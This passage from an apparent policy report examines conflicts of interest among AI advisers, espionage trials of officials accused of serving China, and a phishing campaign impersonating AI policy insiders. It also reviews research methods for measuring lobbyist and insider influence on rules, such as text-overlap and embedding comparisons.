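| Matt Clifford | Wrote the UK's AI plan | Start-up investments | Declared to the government | Recommendations carry his name; effect on copyright policy unclear |
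| Institute staff | Models, tests and guidance | Past or future jobs at developers | Usually public, except for hopes of a future job | None known |
| Michael LoSapio | None at CISA until confirmed | Job at Palantir | Yes | None |
| Jensen Huang | PCAST member and presidential adviser | Nvidia; alleged exposure to Chinese intelligence | Nvidia role public; relationship reported only in October 2026 | None known |

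### The case for appointing them

Governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked for AI companies, invested in them or taken money from funders with views about those companies. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, notes that the experts at the US institute, now called CAISI, may lack advanced cybersecurity skills or access to classified information. A government that excluded everyone with past ties to the industry would have to rely even more on what developers told it.

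Sean Cairncross's career shows the drawback of appointing officials who lack expertise. A long-time Republican Party official, he became national cyber director with little experience in the field and helped lead the response to Claude Mythos Preview. The White House replaced him in November 2026, and a person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had been a senior cybersecurity executive at companies including Unilever, a consumer goods company. Companies that defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks employ experts who have much less to gain from weak rules for AI developers.

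The argument from expertise is strongest for people who test models, since few outside the developers have done comparable work, and weaker for senior advisers. Sacks's reported objections to the May draft were that voluntary testing might amount to licensing and that a later president might make testing compulsory. These are political judgements that someone without investments could have made just as well. How long a proper test takes is a technical question, but no one has publicly explained why 30 days would be enough.

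### Would the usual safeguards have helped?

**Cooling-off periods** restrict what people do after leaving office, so they would not have kept out Sacks or Clifford, who already had their interests when they were appointed. US law also bars many senior officials from lobbying their old department on someone else's behalf for a year after they leave, but Sacks could call the president to give his own opinion, and he still had an advisory post. The French conditions addressed the right danger in O's case, but they could not stop Mensch from making the same arguments to ministers with O's advice. A longer ban would not have prevented that either, and it would have deterred some good candidates. Cooling-off rules seem most useful for institute staff, who could otherwise leave an evaluation of a developer unfinished and join that developer the next week.

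Recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect one's interests, works well when those interests are few. Clifford could have left the copyright recommendation to someone else and still written most of the plan. An AI czar with hundreds of AI investments would have to recuse himself from most of his job, which is why the White House used waivers. Selling the investments is better, but it can be expensive. Congress lets ordinary officials defer capital gains tax when they have to sell investments to avoid a conflict, but excludes special government employees, who often have the most to sell. Extending the deferral to special government employees who sell all their relevant investments would reduce the need for waivers at a modest cost. Neither recusal nor a sale would have addressed the concerns about RAND, because its funding supports the whole institution.

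**Published drafting records** would have helped in more of these cases than either of the other safeguards. Lennett could compare the two versions of Trump's order because someone had leaked the first one to the press. A public record could have stated who asked for 30 days, what reason they gave and what they owned. It could also have listed RAND's proposals for Biden's order. Officials would object that they need to discuss ideas in private. They do need privacy for their own arguments, but much less for requests from people with a declared outside interest.

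Such a record would need to include phone calls. According to The Decoder, Sacks called Trump without telling even his own staff, so a log of written comments would have missed the conversation that seems to have mattered most. Presidents will resist logging their calls, but they could at least require advisers to report any conversation about a draft that affects their own investments.

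## Officials prosecuted for covertly serving foreign governments

Governments mostly knew about the interests of the advisers described above. Covert capture requires a hidden interest, and a criminal trial is the hardest test of a claim that an official had one. Three people who worked in public offices have recently faced trial on charges of secretly serving China, though none of the cases is about an AI rule. Jian Guo was an aide in the European Parliament, John Rogers was an economist at the US Federal Reserve, and Linda Sun was an aide to two governors of New York.

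Prosecutors accused Guo and Rogers of passing on information, and Sun of changing what her office said and whom it met. Sun's alleged conduct is much closer to rewriting a clause, though her jury deadlocked on every count.

### Jian Guo in the European Parliament

Guo, a German citizen, worked from 2019 to 2024 for Maximilian Krah, who represented the far-right party Alternative for Germany in the European Parliament. On 30 September 2025, a court in Dresden sentenced Guo to four years and nine months in prison for spying for China, according to IANS's *German lawmaker's former aide convicted for spying for China*. He had denied wrongdoing.

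TRT World's *German court convicts ex-aide to far-right AfD politician of spying for China* reports that the judge said Guo had shared information from the Parliament with Chinese intelligence and spied on Chinese dissidents in Europe. The information reportedly covered negotiations and decisions from September 2019 until his arrest in April 2024. The Parliament was negotiating the EU AI Act for much of that time, though neither account of the verdict connects Guo to those negotiations. Prosecutors alleged that he had worked for a Chinese intelligence service since 2002. If so, he was an agent long before Krah hired him, and a thorough check of his foreign contacts might have found signs of it.

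Krah told the court that everyone on his staff could open his personal account, including his emails, appointments and documents, so Guo had little need to break into anything. Krah said he had known nothing about the spying, and he tightened his office's security after the arrest. Stöber (2026) observes in *Wenn es vor Gericht hoch her geht* that other German espionage trials have also exposed security gaps that close only gradually.

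The court also gave an accomplice, Yaqi X, a suspended sentence of one year and nine months. She worked for a logistics company at Leipzig airport and passed Guo information about shipments of military equipment. She admitted sharing it but denied knowing that it was for espionage. Her admission presumably helped prosecutors, because Guo, as a parliamentary aide, had no ordinary reason to collect such information.

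German prosecutors can win an espionage conviction without showing that a secret reached a foreign state. A court in Koblenz sentenced an American contractor at a US military base to two years and eight months for offering sensitive information to Chinese state bodies, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *US-Amerikaner wegen Spionage verurteilt*. Police arrested him before he handed anything over. The court thought that he had acted because he fell out with his employer, and that the Chinese side had shown no particular interest.

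### John Rogers at the Federal Reserve

Rogers was a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve's international finance division from 2010 to 2021. Prosecutors charged him in January 2025, alleging that he gave restricted information to Chinese intelligence officers who posed as graduate students. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*, the information included briefing books for the Fed's governors, deliberations about tariffs on China, and details of interest rate discussions and forthcoming announcements. Prosecutors said he emailed documents to his personal account or printed them before trips to China, then met the officers in hotel rooms under the guise of teaching classes. They also said a Chinese university paid him about $450,000 in 2023 as a part-time professor.

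Such information can be worth a lot even if the recipient cannot change any decision. China held about $816 billion of US debt in October 2024. If an interest rate announcement moved the value of those holdings by 0.5%, China would gain or lose about $4 billion, and a government that knew the decision early could trade to capture some of the gain or avoid some of the loss. Trading on an early draft of an AI rule would probably earn far less.

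On 3 February 2026, a jury in Washington acquitted Rogers of conspiring to steal the information for China and convicted him only of making a false statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). Six years earlier, the Fed's inspector general had asked him whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Fed, and he had answered "Never".

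If the jury convicted Rogers over that answer, it must have concluded that he had shared restricted information with somebody, but not necessarily that he knew he was dealing with spies. Jurors don't give reasons, so they may instead have doubted that the documents were trade secrets or that he had agreed to a plan. Linda Sun's prosecutors face a similar difficulty, and Linwei Ding's prosecutors did too. They proved that Ding took Google's files but not that he took them for the Chinese state.

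In July, the judge sentenced Rogers to 38 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for five years, and his lawyers had asked for no more than the nearly 18 months he had already spent in custody, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison* goes well beyond the verdict, describing how Rogers stripped classification markings from documents and collected information that a Chinese operative, Hummin Lee, had specifically requested. These details come from court papers and may be accurate, but Rogers was not convicted of espionage, so citing the press release as proof that he spied overstates the case.

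The inspector general questioned Rogers in February 2020, about five years before prosecutors charged him. An AI office might draft, adopt and revise a rule in that time, so even a successful prosecution would probably come too late to protect its text.

### Linda Sun in the New York governor's office

Sun worked for New York State from 2012 to 2023, including as deputy chief diversity officer under Governor Andrew Cuomo and deputy chief of staff under his successor, Kathy Hochul. Prosecutors charged her under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), among other laws. FARA requires people to register with the Justice Department if they carry out political activities in the United States as agents of a foreign government or party. Knowingly and wilfully failing to register is a crime.

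The central question under FARA is whether Sun acted at the order, request or direction of Chinese officials. Prosecutors don't have to show that her advice was bad or that New York lost anything by it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that she kept Taiwanese representatives away from both governors, shaped the governors' public statements to suit Beijing, and issued invitation letters to Chinese officials without permission.

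Some of the alleged acts look like ordinary political advice. In January 2019, Cuomo's chief of staff circulated a list of representatives and asked for any "flags". Sun flagged two who represented Taiwan. She said that if they came, they would probably announce that the governor had invited them, which would give the Taiwanese government recognition. An honest adviser could have given the same warning. Her advice did not contradict any policy, because neither governor had one on meeting Taiwanese representatives.

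That July, Taiwan's office in New York invited Sun and the governor to a 12 July banquet with Taiwan's president. Within minutes, according to the indictment, Sun forwarded the invitation to an official at the Chinese consulate and texted, "I already blocked it". The next day, she declined on the governor's behalf, saying he was hosting a staff activity day on that date. The activity day was on 11 July, and prosecutors say there is no record that she checked his schedule before declining.

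Prosecutors say Chinese representatives rewarded Sun with benefits including help with millions of dollars in transactions for her husband's businesses, a job for her cousin, event tickets, and salted ducks prepared by a consular official's chef. They separately accuse the couple of profiting from state contracts for protective equipment during the pandemic.

Newsday reports that her lawyers argued she was just doing her job by promoting good relations between New York and Beijing. One of them, Jarrod Schaeffer, said she "never had to register as a foreign agent because she wasn't one".

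The government called 41 witnesses. Judge Brian Cogan declared a mistrial on 22 December 2025 after the jury deadlocked on all 19 counts, according to WABC's *Judge declares mistrial in corruption case against Linda Sun* (2025). The mistrial does not clear Sun, but she remains presumed innocent. The jury also deadlocked on the financial charges, so the result does not show whether covert influence was the weakest part of the case.

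In early 2026, prosecutors offered plea deals to Sun and her husband, Chris Hu. Cogan set a tentative retrial date of 18 January 2027, according to amNewYork's *Linda Sun’s defense reveals that they have not been paid*. The couple's lawyers warned that they might have to withdraw because the government had frozen the money for their legal fees.

Hochul's press secretary told ABC News, in a statement carried by 102.3 Lite FM, that the governor's office dismissed Sun in March 2023 after finding evidence of misconduct and immediately told law enforcement. But according to the indictment, the FBI had interviewed Sun in July 2020, 14 months before she became Hochul's deputy chief of staff. The governor's office may not have known about the interview, in which case the people deciding whether to promote her lacked information the FBI already had.

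### What made proof possible

Leaks are easier to prove than influence because transferring information can leave a record. A restricted Fed document in a private email account needs an explanation. Sun's job gave her a reason to advise on invitations and deal with the Chinese consulate, so prosecutors had to rely on evidence of why she gave the advice she did.

Lu Jianwang was not an official, but his conviction is a useful comparison. AP's *Jury convicts man accused of running secret Chinese spy outpost* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Brooklyn jury found he had acted as an illegal foreign agent by running a Chinese police outpost in Manhattan. His lawyer called it a paperwork case, much as Sun's lawyers had. But jurors saw a banner from the outpost that called it an overseas service station of the Fuzhou police, and no ordinary job explained why Lu would open one. They acquitted him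 of a related conspiracy charge but convicted him of obstructing justice by deleting messages that prosecutors said contained orders from Beijing. Deleting messages can therefore lead to an obstruction charge even when it destroys evidence of the original offense.

Instructions from a handler are the most direct proof, because a FARA violation depends on whether the foreign government asked for the act. Reports back to the handler are nearly as good, and one text message can be stronger evidence than years of advice that favors the foreign government. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 90% of secret agents in Sun's post would advise the governor to avoid a Taiwanese event, but 60% of honest aides would too. That advice would multiply the odds that an aide is an agent by only 1.5. If 50% of agents but only 2% of honest aides would tell the consulate within minutes that they had blocked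 an invitation, that message would multiply the odds by 25.

Payments help establish motive, but they are often ambiguous. Rogers's reported $450,000 came two years after he left the Fed and was pay for a legitimate kind of job. A foreign government can also reward an official by sending business to a relative, who can say he won it on merit. Linking a payment to a decision is much easier if messages mention both.

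Lies are easier to prove, because a jury can compare what someone said with what they did. An AI office could, with little effort, ask everyone who works on a draft to state in writing whether anyone outside the office has asked them to change it. Some covert agents would lie, but if investigators later found the request, they would have evidence of a false statement as well as a disputed edit.

### When an official only edits a draft

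Suppose an official at an AI office narrows a reporting duty from "any security incident" to "any material security incident" because she thinks trivial reports would overwhelm her colleagues. A foreign government also wants this change, to help a developer it supports, but she has had no contact with that government and receives nothing from it. Investigators would find an edit she had authority to make, a plausible reason for it, and a foreign beneficiary, but she would have committed no offence.

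Investigators might find the same evidence about an official who merely shares a foreign government's opinions as about a careful agent who took instructions only in person and expected her reward years later. A court could not tell the two apart, and it should acquit both. This standard lets some covert agents go free, but a looser one would make it dangerous for any official to hold an opinion that a foreign government happens to share.

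The hardest cases involve officials who sincerely agree with the foreign government they help. A diplomat might look for such officials and ask them for small favours. Sincere agreement would not excuse an official who also acted as that government's agent, but it would make the agency harder to prove because she could say she would have done the same anyway. FARA covers only foreign principals, so it would not apply if the hidden beneficiary were an American AI company. Prosecutors would then need bribery or fraud law, which would usually require evidence of a corrupt payment or deal.

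An office can act on weaker evidence than a court needs. New York dismissed Sun 18 months before prosecutors charged her. An office could also take a much smaller step than dismissal and move an official to another file while it checks an undisclosed contact. That could protect a draft without accusing anyone of spying.

### Outsiders who borrowed insiders' names

Foreign governments can also seek information about AI policy without recruiting an official. On 1 October 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers it believes work for China had impersonated well-known Americans to get into the email accounts of AI policy experts. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes the campaign, drawing on Reuters and CNN.

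In February, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July, it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and the economist Caroline Crebo-Rediker, formerly of the State Department. It emailed experts to invite them to join a fictitious AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, it sent malware or tried to trick recipients into giving up their passwords. One of the targets was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre.

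These hackers were outsiders whom neither Anthropic nor the White House had given any access, and nothing suggests that the people they impersonated were involved. They relied on trust in insiders' names, so vetting Anthropic's staff would not have stopped them. Stan does not report any of the attempts succeeding.

Proofpoint linked the group to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations. The targets are weak evidence of China's involvement if the campaign is also used to show that China is interested in AI policy, because the attribution then partly assumes that interest. The malware and servers are more independent evidence, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

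Proofpoint concluded that the hackers were seeking information about US policymaking rather than technology. This fits their targets, who were experts on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. Such people's inboxes may contain unpublished drafts or emails from officials about what a department is likely to accept. The group targeted fewer than ten people, which suggests a specific interest rather than a large operation.

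There is no report that the hackers tried to change a policy. But someone who controlled an expert's account could send officials comments in that expert's name, and the officials might give them more weight than an anonymous submission. An AI office that consults experts by email could guard against this by calling them on a number it already has to confirm important changes.

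## Studies that measure the influence of insiders on policy

Researchers can study whether officials with a certain interest act differently, on average, from similar officials without it. This is easier than determining whether one official served a hidden interest, which courts have to do and often can't. Some of the best evidence comes from natural experiments, which are events that change someone's connections or prospects without changing their knowledge or character. Economists have studied such events in US lobbying and patent examination, where public records are unusually detailed.

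### What a lobbyist loses when a senator leaves

Many lobbyists in Washington used to work for a member of Congress. Clients may hire them because they understand how Congress works, or because their former boss will take their calls. An experienced former aide usually offers both, so it is hard to tell which one the client is paying for.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines how the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress changed when that member left office. A senator's departure makes the connection much less useful but doesn't reduce the former aide's knowledge of the Senate. US lobbying firms must report what each client pays and which lobbyists serve that client, so the researchers could track lobbyists' revenue in six-month periods from 1998 to 2008. During that time, 88 lobbyists lost a connection to a senator and 145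 lost one to a House member.

The researchers compared lobbyists whose former bosses had left Congress with lobbyists whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. When a senator left, the former aide's revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical ex-staffer. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, and it was still about 20% lower three years later. For House members, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

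Blanes i Vidal and colleagues count the full value of a contract for every lobbyist named on it, so a $40,000 contract with four lobbyists adds $40,000 to each person's total. The $182,000 loss is therefore closer to what the lobbyist's whole team stopped earning than to a cut in the lobbyist's own pay. The loss was larger when the senator had been powerful, and was 36% for lobbyists connected to members of the Finance Committee.

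Expertise is the main rival explanation. General expertise cannot explain such a sudden fall, but knowledge of a particular senator could. A former aide knows what her senator cares about and which arguments convince him, and this knowledge loses its value at the same time as her friendship with him. Some clients may have been paying for good advice on how to persuade him.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also measured only what clients paid, and they have no direct evidence that clients obtained more favorable laws. Companies presumably expect something for their money, but they might get only a meeting. The finding does not establish that anyone's connections changed the text of any law or rule, but it is a good reason to watch lobbyists who recently worked for the official in charge of a rule.

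### Patent examiners and their future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines policy more directly because it uses data on officials' decisions. US patent examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. A patent attorney at these firms can start on as much as $160,000 a year, while an examiner with two years' experience typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000.

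Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over one million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and those examiners' later employers. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners cannot choose easy applications from a favoured firm. After allowing for differences between examiners and between firms, the researchers found that examiners' approval rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for applications from the firm that later hired them. Across all their calculations, the relative increase ranged from 12.6% to 17.6%.

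An innocent explanation is that a firm sent an examiner good applications, she came to admire it, and she then applied for a job there. Several results count against this:

- Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points. They may have been trying to please several possible employers in a place where they wanted to live.
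- The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring more.
- Examiners who later left were more lenient towards firms near their old university. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

The citations are the most persuasive evidence. Citations are only a rough measure of a patent's quality, but these patents received fewer than average. If examiners had simply admired good work, the patents should have received more.

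The paper has not been through peer review, and it does not show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern, so an examiner may have been lenient without discussing a job.

An average over a million decisions is also weak evidence about any one person. Suppose an honest examiner approves 65% of a firm's applications and a biased one approves 75%. A single approval raises the odds that an examiner is biased by only about 15% (0.75 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.15). Over 100 applications, the biased examiner would approve about ten more than the honest one, which is roughly twice the typical variation from chance. An official at an AI office may write only one reporting clause in her career, so nobody could detect a bias of this size from her decisions alone.

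### When strictness helps a career

The hope of an industry job could also make officials stricter, because a law firm that defends companies against a regulator may want to hire the lawyer who gave it the most trouble. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules for financial markets. The study found that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired the agency's harsher lawyers.

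This fits the idea that ambition makes regulators tougher, but the firms may have chosen people who would have been tough anyway. The result was also not specific to particular defendants, so it doesn't show whether the lawyers went easier on clients of the firms they hoped to join. Earlier studies of bank examiners tended to find no evidence of capture. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether research presents the revolving door as desirable can depend on the agency.

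Both effects could easily occur in the same AI office. Someone who tests models might be lenient with a developer she wants to join. Someone who drafts rules might make them demanding and complicated so that companies would pay well for someone who understands them. If half the staff became more lenient and the other half became stricter by the same amount, a study would find no average effect, even though job prospects had influenced everyone.

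### How to compare a lobbyist's text with a rule

Patent examiners make many decisions that a researcher can count as yes or no, but a drafting team produces text. Researchers who study rules therefore often look for a lobbyist's requests in the wording. Suppose a draft, a trade association's letter and the final rule contain these sentences:

| Document | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Draft | Developers must report any security incident within three days |
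| Letter | Developers must report any material security incident within ten days |
| Final rule | Developers must report any material security incident within seven days |

A simple method splits each sentence into overlapping three-word sequences, such as "report any material" and "any material security". The letter and the final rule have eight sequences each and share six. Together they contain ten different sequences, so their overlap is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. The overlap between the letter and the draft is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, so the final rule is closer to the letter's wording than the draft was.

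However, three of the six shared sequences were already in the draft, so they are not evidence of the association's influence. A better measure counts only the sequences that are new in the final rule. Three of these five match the letter, all because of the word "material".

Newer methods try to compare meaning. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researcher calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists. A cosine near 1 means that the model represents the texts very similarly. This method can find requests that the drafters paraphrased, but it can also understate the importance of a small edit. For example, suppose a crude version only records which words each sentence contains. The draft has nine words, the final rule has ten, and they share eight, so the cosine is 8 ÷ √(9 × 10), or about 0.84. The sentences score as very similar,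 although the word "material" might exempt most incidents from reporting.

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, used methods of this kind to compare almost 49,000 position papers from 2,558 lobby groups with speeches and amendments by members of the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019. Since nobody has a complete list of which groups work with which members, they checked their results against retweets and published meetings. Their best method ranked a member and lobby group with a known link above a pair without one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

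Suresh and colleagues do not claim that a match proves influence. Retweets are a weak check on whether it does, because people mostly retweet those they already agree with. The study also leaves out individual companies, on the grounds that trade associations mostly represent them, so it would miss a developer that lobbied alone. It compares lobbyists' papers with what members said and proposed, but does not track whether the wording reached the final law.

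*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on influence on final rules and reports mixed results. Early studies of US regulation found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence through public comments, whereas later studies with more data found that they did. But computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at best weak associations between what commenters requested and what the final rules said.

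One of the reviewed studies, by Love, covers 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time when an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. The fact that an agency cited a company's letter is therefore weak evidence that the letter influenced the rule.

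### False matches and missed deletions

A match can come from a shared source. For example, the association and the drafter might each have taken the word "material" from an existing financial regulation. Shared software can also produce matches. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to the same AI writing tool raised the average similarity of petitions by 23%. An official and a lobbyist who ask the same chatbot to improve a clause could end up with similar wording without having been in contact.

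Lawyers also reuse stock phrases. "Without undue delay" is so common in European law that finding it in both a company's letter and a rule is very weak evidence of influence. Comparisons of meaning have the same problem. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) compared the EU AI Act with texts on several ethical theories and found that duty-based ethics matched it best. But laws are full of duties and prohibitions whatever their drafters' philosophy, so the study recommends comparing other laws with the same texts as a baseline. Research on lobbying needs a similar baseline.

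Text comparison can also miss successful lobbying completely. Suppose the draft rule had continued with the words "including incidents in models used only internally", and a company persuaded the office to delete them. The deletion would leave no new wording in the final rule to match with the company's letter.

Suresh and colleagues had a similar problem. They used a language model to describe what a lobbyist would want from each amendment, but its explanations tended to be made up when an amendment deleted or added a whole article. They therefore restricted this step to amendments that modified existing articles, which excluded about 16,000 of almost 105,000 amendments. A researcher can find deletions, such as the removal of the EU Code's duty to check datasets, by comparing successive drafts. This requires access to the draft that contained the deleted text.

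### What experts say about AI companies

In research on AI policy, interviews can cover private meetings and informal pressure that leave no text to compare. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke with experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States.

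| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
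| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, or offer benefits such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slow down official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Send policymakers more material than they can assess | 1 |

The revolving door was not among the six most common answers. Some experts did not consider it a major issue yet, while others expected it to grow once AI rules were in force. One thought it might reach the scale seen in the defence industry, because a company's fortunes could depend on "how one line of law is interpreted". A former congressional staffer said that adding technical experts to congressional offices sometimes makes those offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Industry-funded fellowships could plausibly have this effect without anyone hiding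 anything.

The table shows how many experts considered a channel important, not how much the channel changed policy. Experts can only report what they notice, so the method is particularly bad at detecting covert capture. The researchers also did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the industry could not give its side.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might well disagree about which policies count as regulatory capture. Most did not think US AI policy had already been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The study covers only industry influence, not the philanthropic influence that critics see at RAND, where Wei was a fellow.

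### Counts of lobbyists, examples and citations

Public records can show how much effort companies put into lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. One of their experts said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior figures at the European Commission in 2023. These figures measure effort and access, but not whether the lobbying changed policy.

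*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 249 instances of companies and governments weakening oversight, most often by framing public debate or by breaking or stretching existing laws. The examples include former policymakers who went to work for or advise major AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The catalogue is useful for recognising the range of tactics, but its idea of capture is very broad. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has not necessarily influenced anyone who writes or enforces it. The catalogue also can't show how often the same tactics fail.

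Tran and colleagues used a more systematic sample of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government consultations and proposed rules related to AI. They had a language model extract the sources each comment cited. In a test, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations that people had marked.

Companies cited fewer sources in their public comments than any other kind of organisation, which suggests that they were not using the comments to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from companies, and about eight times as many research articles. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as companies, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, including roughly three times as many legal sources. Companies may therefore be leaving some of the formal argument to the associations that represent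 them.

Tran and colleagues conclude that companies do not seem to capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. This counters a common suspicion, but it covers only the most visible channel of influence. A company that can explain its case in a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in a public comment, and an insider who can edit the policy text does not need to comment at all. The study also measures the evidence commenters supplied, not what officials did with it.

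### What a convincing test would need

To connect a drafter's interests with a change in an AI rule, a researcher would need every dated draft, including unpublished drafts, and a record of who made and who requested each edit. The researcher would also need a record, made before the work began, of drafters' past employers, investments and outside income, so that nobody could search for a suspicious connection after seeing the result.

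The hardest requirement is a comparison group. Suppose companies ask an office for 200 changes, and drafters with industry ties handle half of the requests. Those drafters accept 30 of their 100 requests, while their colleagues accept 20 of the other 100. Even without favouritism, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. If each group handled 400 requests and accepted them at the same rates, that probability would fall to about one in 1,000. A single rule may not attract that many requests, so several offices might have to pool their records.

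Drafters with industry experience may also get the most technical clauses, where companies' objections are more often justified. An office could avoid this problem by assigning each clause at random to a drafter qualified to handle it, much as the patent office allocates applications within a specialist unit.

Undeclared interests would still distort the result. A drafter who secretly served a developer would be counted in the group without ties, and her favours would make the two groups look more alike. Tabakovic and Wollmann avoided this problem because examiners' later jobs revealed interests they had never had to declare. An AI office could track where its drafters work over the next few years, then review their earlier edits. This would not expose a drafter secretly paid by a foreign government, because she might never change jobs.
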